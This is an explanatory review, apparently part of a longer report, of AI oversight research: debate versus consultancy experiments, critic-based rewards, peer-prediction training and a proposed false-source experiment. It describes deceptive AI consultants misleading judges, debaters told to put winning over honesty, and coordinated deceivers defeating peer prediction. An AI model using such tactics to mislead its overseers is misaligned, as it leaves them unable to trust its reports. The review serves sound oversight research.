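All the scenarios state their rules, including how often good and bad partners succeed and how likely they are to change. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can reason from known probabilities, not whether it can discover them. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, but this didn't guarantee good decisions. It corrected six of Haiku's eight errors in comparable decisions but introduced five new ones.

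### Long records and patient deceivers

The histories in these experiments are short, with at most eight past questions in Zhou and colleagues' work and three decisions in Chu and Huang's scenarios. Eight questions are plenty when one peer is always right and the others are always wrong, but real sources differ less, and a short record often doesn't show which is better, as with forecasters. If one source is right 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the better one is ahead only 64 percent of the time after five perfectly graded questions, and about 98 percent after fifty. These experiments don't show whether a model can keep an accurate tally over that many answers.

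They also leave out the case where the model can't grade the past answers and the deceivers cooperate. In the sample history that Zhou and colleagues print, the three deceivers give three different wrong answers to every question. If they had all given the same wrong answer each time, a model that couldn't grade the answers would have seen a consistent three-to-one majority.

A source's record may also cover a different subject from the claim being judged, like the manufacturer's record on minor ingredients. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives models the accuracy records of invented informants, then compares how much those records affect belief in natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. The test doesn't treat either explanation as correct, so it measures how widely a model applies a record rather than whether it should.

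The flip test comes closest to simulating a patient deceiver like the manufacturer's source, but the researchers made the trusted peer mislead the model on an ordinary question rather than wait for an important one. Zhou and colleagues suggest including more misleading examples in training, but a reward for average accuracy might not teach much caution. If the trusted peer misled the model in one case out of a hundred, Gemini's figures imply an average accuracy of 96.2 percent with the two-step method, still far above the 85.6 percent it achieved alone. Training would therefore keep rewarding trust unless the penalty for being misled were proportional to the harm that resulted.

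## Debate and other oversight experiments with contested evidence

The models in those experiments had to judge their peers without help. In a debate, a second system gains if it can show the judge that the first one relied on a bad source. How much this helps depends on what the second system can find out about the source. Most debate experiments have not tested this, because they give both sides a document that is true by definition.

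### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, on questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted exact quotes. In consultancy, one person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice the space per turn.

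*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with AI debaters. A tool checked each quote against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotes. The table shows the percentage of questions on which judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
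|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (2023) | 84 | 74 | |
| Models debating, people judging (2024) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Models debating, models judging (2024) | 76 | 54 | 48 |

Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues got better results partly by having the model write 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

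Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone, but not better than when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from showing judges passages they couldn't otherwise see.

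### What a verified quote settles

In these experiments, the story defines the right answer, so a verified quote in effect comes from a source with a reliability of 1. The official deciding about the food additive has no such source. A tool could confirm that a laboratory's report contains the words "no liver damage", but that claim would be only as reliable as the laboratory.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence such as quotes from "trusted sources or data", but someone would still have to decide which sources to trust.

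The story experiments show that debate can counter selective quotation. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues studied, 52 percent of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but must find it first. In 46 percent of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

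### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used disputed facts instead of fiction. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, such as that the virus was man-made and that vaccines didn't work.

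Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. In three rounds of discussion, either two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides or one copy argued for an assigned answer. The judge could ask questions in each round and then answered again. Each condition produced 448 sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 69.0 percent with debate and 64.3 percent with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

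The consultancy average hides two very different results, which the counts in the study make it possible to separate.

| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the true answer (218) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the false answer (230) | 61% | 37% |
| Debate (448) | 63% | 70% |

Judges were more accurate with a truthful consultant than when judging a debate, and far less accurate with a deceptive consultant. If judges kept responding in the same way, a consultant would give higher average accuracy than debate whenever it told the truth more than about 70 percent of the time. An overseer therefore needs some idea of the consultant's reliability to choose between the two methods.

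Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did, with final Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). But judges in debates did only slightly better than if they had always said 50 percent, which would score 0.25.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because the judges were not equivalent. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

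Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8 percent with debate, about the same as the human judges. It reached 78.5 percent when its prompt described the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and the debaters knew these details. The prompts with personas also contained extra rules about evidence, so the personas may not fully explain the improvement.

### The sources behind the arguments

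The debaters in this study did have false sources. For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected 15 Google results and assembled a pool in which factual sources supported the true version and misinformation supported the false one. Factual sources were easy to find, but finding misinformation often required searching unreliable sites. GPT-4o then expanded the search snippets into longer texts for the debaters to cite, so some of the evidence may have contained details that weren't in the original pages.

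The judges saw the arguments and links but not the source texts. "Verified" also meant much less than in the story experiments, because judges with personas were instructed to count evidence as verified if it came with a web address, whether or not the page supported the claim. The debaters were told that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

This makes the study the closest of the debate experiments to the official's situation. But its main comparisons, between methods and between judges' beliefs, don't show whether debaters exposed the misinformation in the pool or how often judges believed it.

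In one sample transcript, two debaters argued over the true claim that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The debater arguing against it cited a study in which some patients had undetectable antibody levels. The opponent replied that 94 percent of patients in the same study had higher levels than uninfected people. The judge, who had first called the claim false, changed to true with 85 percent confidence. The opponent could correct the misleading argument because both debaters had access to the study.

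Another debate was about the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, which the answer key marks as false. The debater supporting it cited a British finding that 43 percent of male blood donors and 29 percent of female donors had plasma rich in antibodies. The debater also said that university researchers had found three times as many antibodies in men, but linked to the website of a diagnostics business. The opponent didn't question either source and argued instead that women's antibodies last longer. The judge switched from false to true, which counted as an error, although the decision looks reasonable on the evidence presented.

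A consultancy transcript with a model as judge is more worrying. The consultant had to deny the true claim that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the virus. It cited a journal study and a survey by a psychological association, without links. The judge asked for the sample sizes, the participants' backgrounds and the dates, and later whether the studies had allowed for cultural differences. These were good questions about source quality, but the consultant answered them all with convincing details, and the judge accepted the false answer. The judge could not have learned from the conversation whether the studies existed, so its questions only gave the consultant more chances to sound credible.

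The misleading side often cited respectable organisations too. In a sample consultancy about air conditioning, the consultant argued for the false answer with links to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A publisher's reliability score would not have revealed the problem, which lay in how the consultant used the sources.

### Critics and the judges who believe them

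A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes such rewards more accurate. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

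The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers, and the judges could see both the problem and the proposed solution. The researchers measured how well the judges recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting both equally. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problems themselves.

| Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
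|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(A simpler prompt reduced the gain in the top row to 7.3 points.)

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. This reduction is especially useful in training, since approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an overseer could save money by asking for one independent critique.

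Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check instead of testimony to summarise. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and both failed for the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' scores, so a judge who just copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying would not have helped in the other two pairs, because the critic was no better than the judge.

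The critic's reliability may therefore explain most of these results. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing it with the judge's before using debate, which resembles Cooke's use of seed questions to weight experts. This comparison would matter much more if the critic were hostile, since a judge who copied the critic would accept its lies. The critics in this study could agree with the proposer and had no assigned falsehood to defend, so the study didn't test hostile critics.

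Judges can respond to style as well as substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that techniques such as unnecessary jargon moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, although both sides had the same evidence.

Model judges may also have less to draw on than people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed model judges with an assigned belief to use only that belief and the debate, not general knowledge. A model that obeyed could not have used what it knew about a source's reputation.

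### Training with peer prediction

Debate still needs a judge who can recognise the better argument. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid this by using peer prediction, which scores answers by how informative they are about other models' answers. They call the weak overseer an "expert", although it may know very little. The expert estimates how likely another model's answer is, reads the answer being scored, and estimates again. The score is

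ln P(other answer, after reading) − ln P(other answer, before reading)

The score is 0.92 if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The expert only needs to predict what another model will write and doesn't have to decide who is right.

To test this as a training method, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was a model about sixty times smaller. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

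Peer prediction seemed to work better when the gap in ability was wide. Direct grading became worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, whereas peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can often predict the other answer by itself, but a weak one depends heavily on what it has just read, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a misleading one does more damage.

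The method's main weakness, as in truth discovery, is that it can fail when several sources are deceptive. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorem on incentives covers a single model that starts deceiving while the rest stay honest, not a group that deceives together. The training experiment was similarly limited, since only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive.

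Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging because judging sources often depends on isolated facts, such as who paid for a study or whether a journal has retracted it. Models can't work out such facts by reasoning, and several may have learned the same errors.

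### When an opponent can expose a bad source

The case for debate rests on the idea that a debater who cites a bad source will be caught. Suppose the opponent challenges a false source with probability e and a true one with probability f. If the opponent lets a source pass, the odds that it is telling the truth should change by a factor of

(1 − f) / (1 − e)

With e = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the odds that a source is true quadruple if the opponent doesn't challenge it, and are divided by e/f, which is also 4, if the opponent does. If the opponent can't tell true sources from false ones, e equals f and both factors are 1. The judge then learns nothing from whether the opponent challenges a source, just as she learns nothing from a blind follower's agreement.

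Debaters with assigned sides have a reason to attack every source that hurts their case. This pushes both e and f towards 1 and makes a bare accusation almost worthless. An objection needs to contain something the judge can check. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theory of interactive proofs, where a question that only asks for clarification can guide later checks but doesn't count as evidence. The good questions in the transcript about men and precautions were of this kind.

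An opponent can often raise points that a non-expert can check. If the manufacturer's debater cites four studies showing that an additive is safe, the opponent may be able to show that three of them restate the fourth, that the quoted sentence leaves out a warning, or that the journal has withdrawn the paper. The official could confirm each point without knowing any toxicology. Being assigned the other answer also gives the opponent a reason to keep searching. In the *DRNOISE* tests, GPT-5.4 often stopped before it found the records that refuted a false document.

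A source is difficult to judge when nobody in the debate can check it. Suppose a laboratory with a clean record invents its liver measurements, and no other laboratory has studied the additive. The opponent can say that nobody has repeated the work, but would say the same about an honest laboratory that had done the only sound study. The official would hear the same debate in both cases. A longer debate or more skilled debaters would not help, because the debaters have no access to the missing information, which is in the laboratory.

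Debaters may also miss the same errors. In the experiments with COVID-19 claims, both debaters were copies of GPT-4o, and a model that trusts a false source may not challenge it when another copy cites it. Using different models would help only to the extent that their errors were independent, and Kohli's panel of nine models suggests that this independence is limited.

Even then, a debate could show the official which source the answer depends on. If both sides agree about everything except one laboratory's measurements, she can use her few checks on those measurements, for example by paying another laboratory to repeat the test. She uses the debate to choose what to investigate, and the investigation supplies the evidence about the source.

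### The missing experiment

None of these studies plants a false document among a debater's sources and measures whether the opponent exposes it. The retrieval experiments described earlier offer most of the materials. Researchers could generate an invented world, as Shah and Ozgur did, and give every publisher in it a record of past claims. They could then run debates under the following conditions:

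1. All the documents are true. This measures how often debaters discredit honest sources.
2. One false document supports the wrong answer, and both debaters can find records that refute it.
3. The same false document is present, but no available record refutes it.
4. Only the debater with the wrong answer can read the full document, and the opponent sees just the quotations.

In half of the debates in each condition, the judge would also see the publishers' records. In some of these debates, the false document would come from a publisher that had always been right before. Comparing the debates with consultancy, and with a judge who reads the documents alone, would show whether any improvement came from the opponent, the records or seeing more evidence.

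The main measurements would be e, f and the judge's accuracy. The experiment would need about 300 debates in each group to detect a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy four times out of five. That is practical with model judges, and about two-thirds as many debates as Rahman and colleagues ran with people. If the argument above is right, debate should help most in the second condition. In the third, the judge should do no better than the publishers' records allow, and when the false document comes from a publisher with a perfect record, the records should make the judge less accurate.
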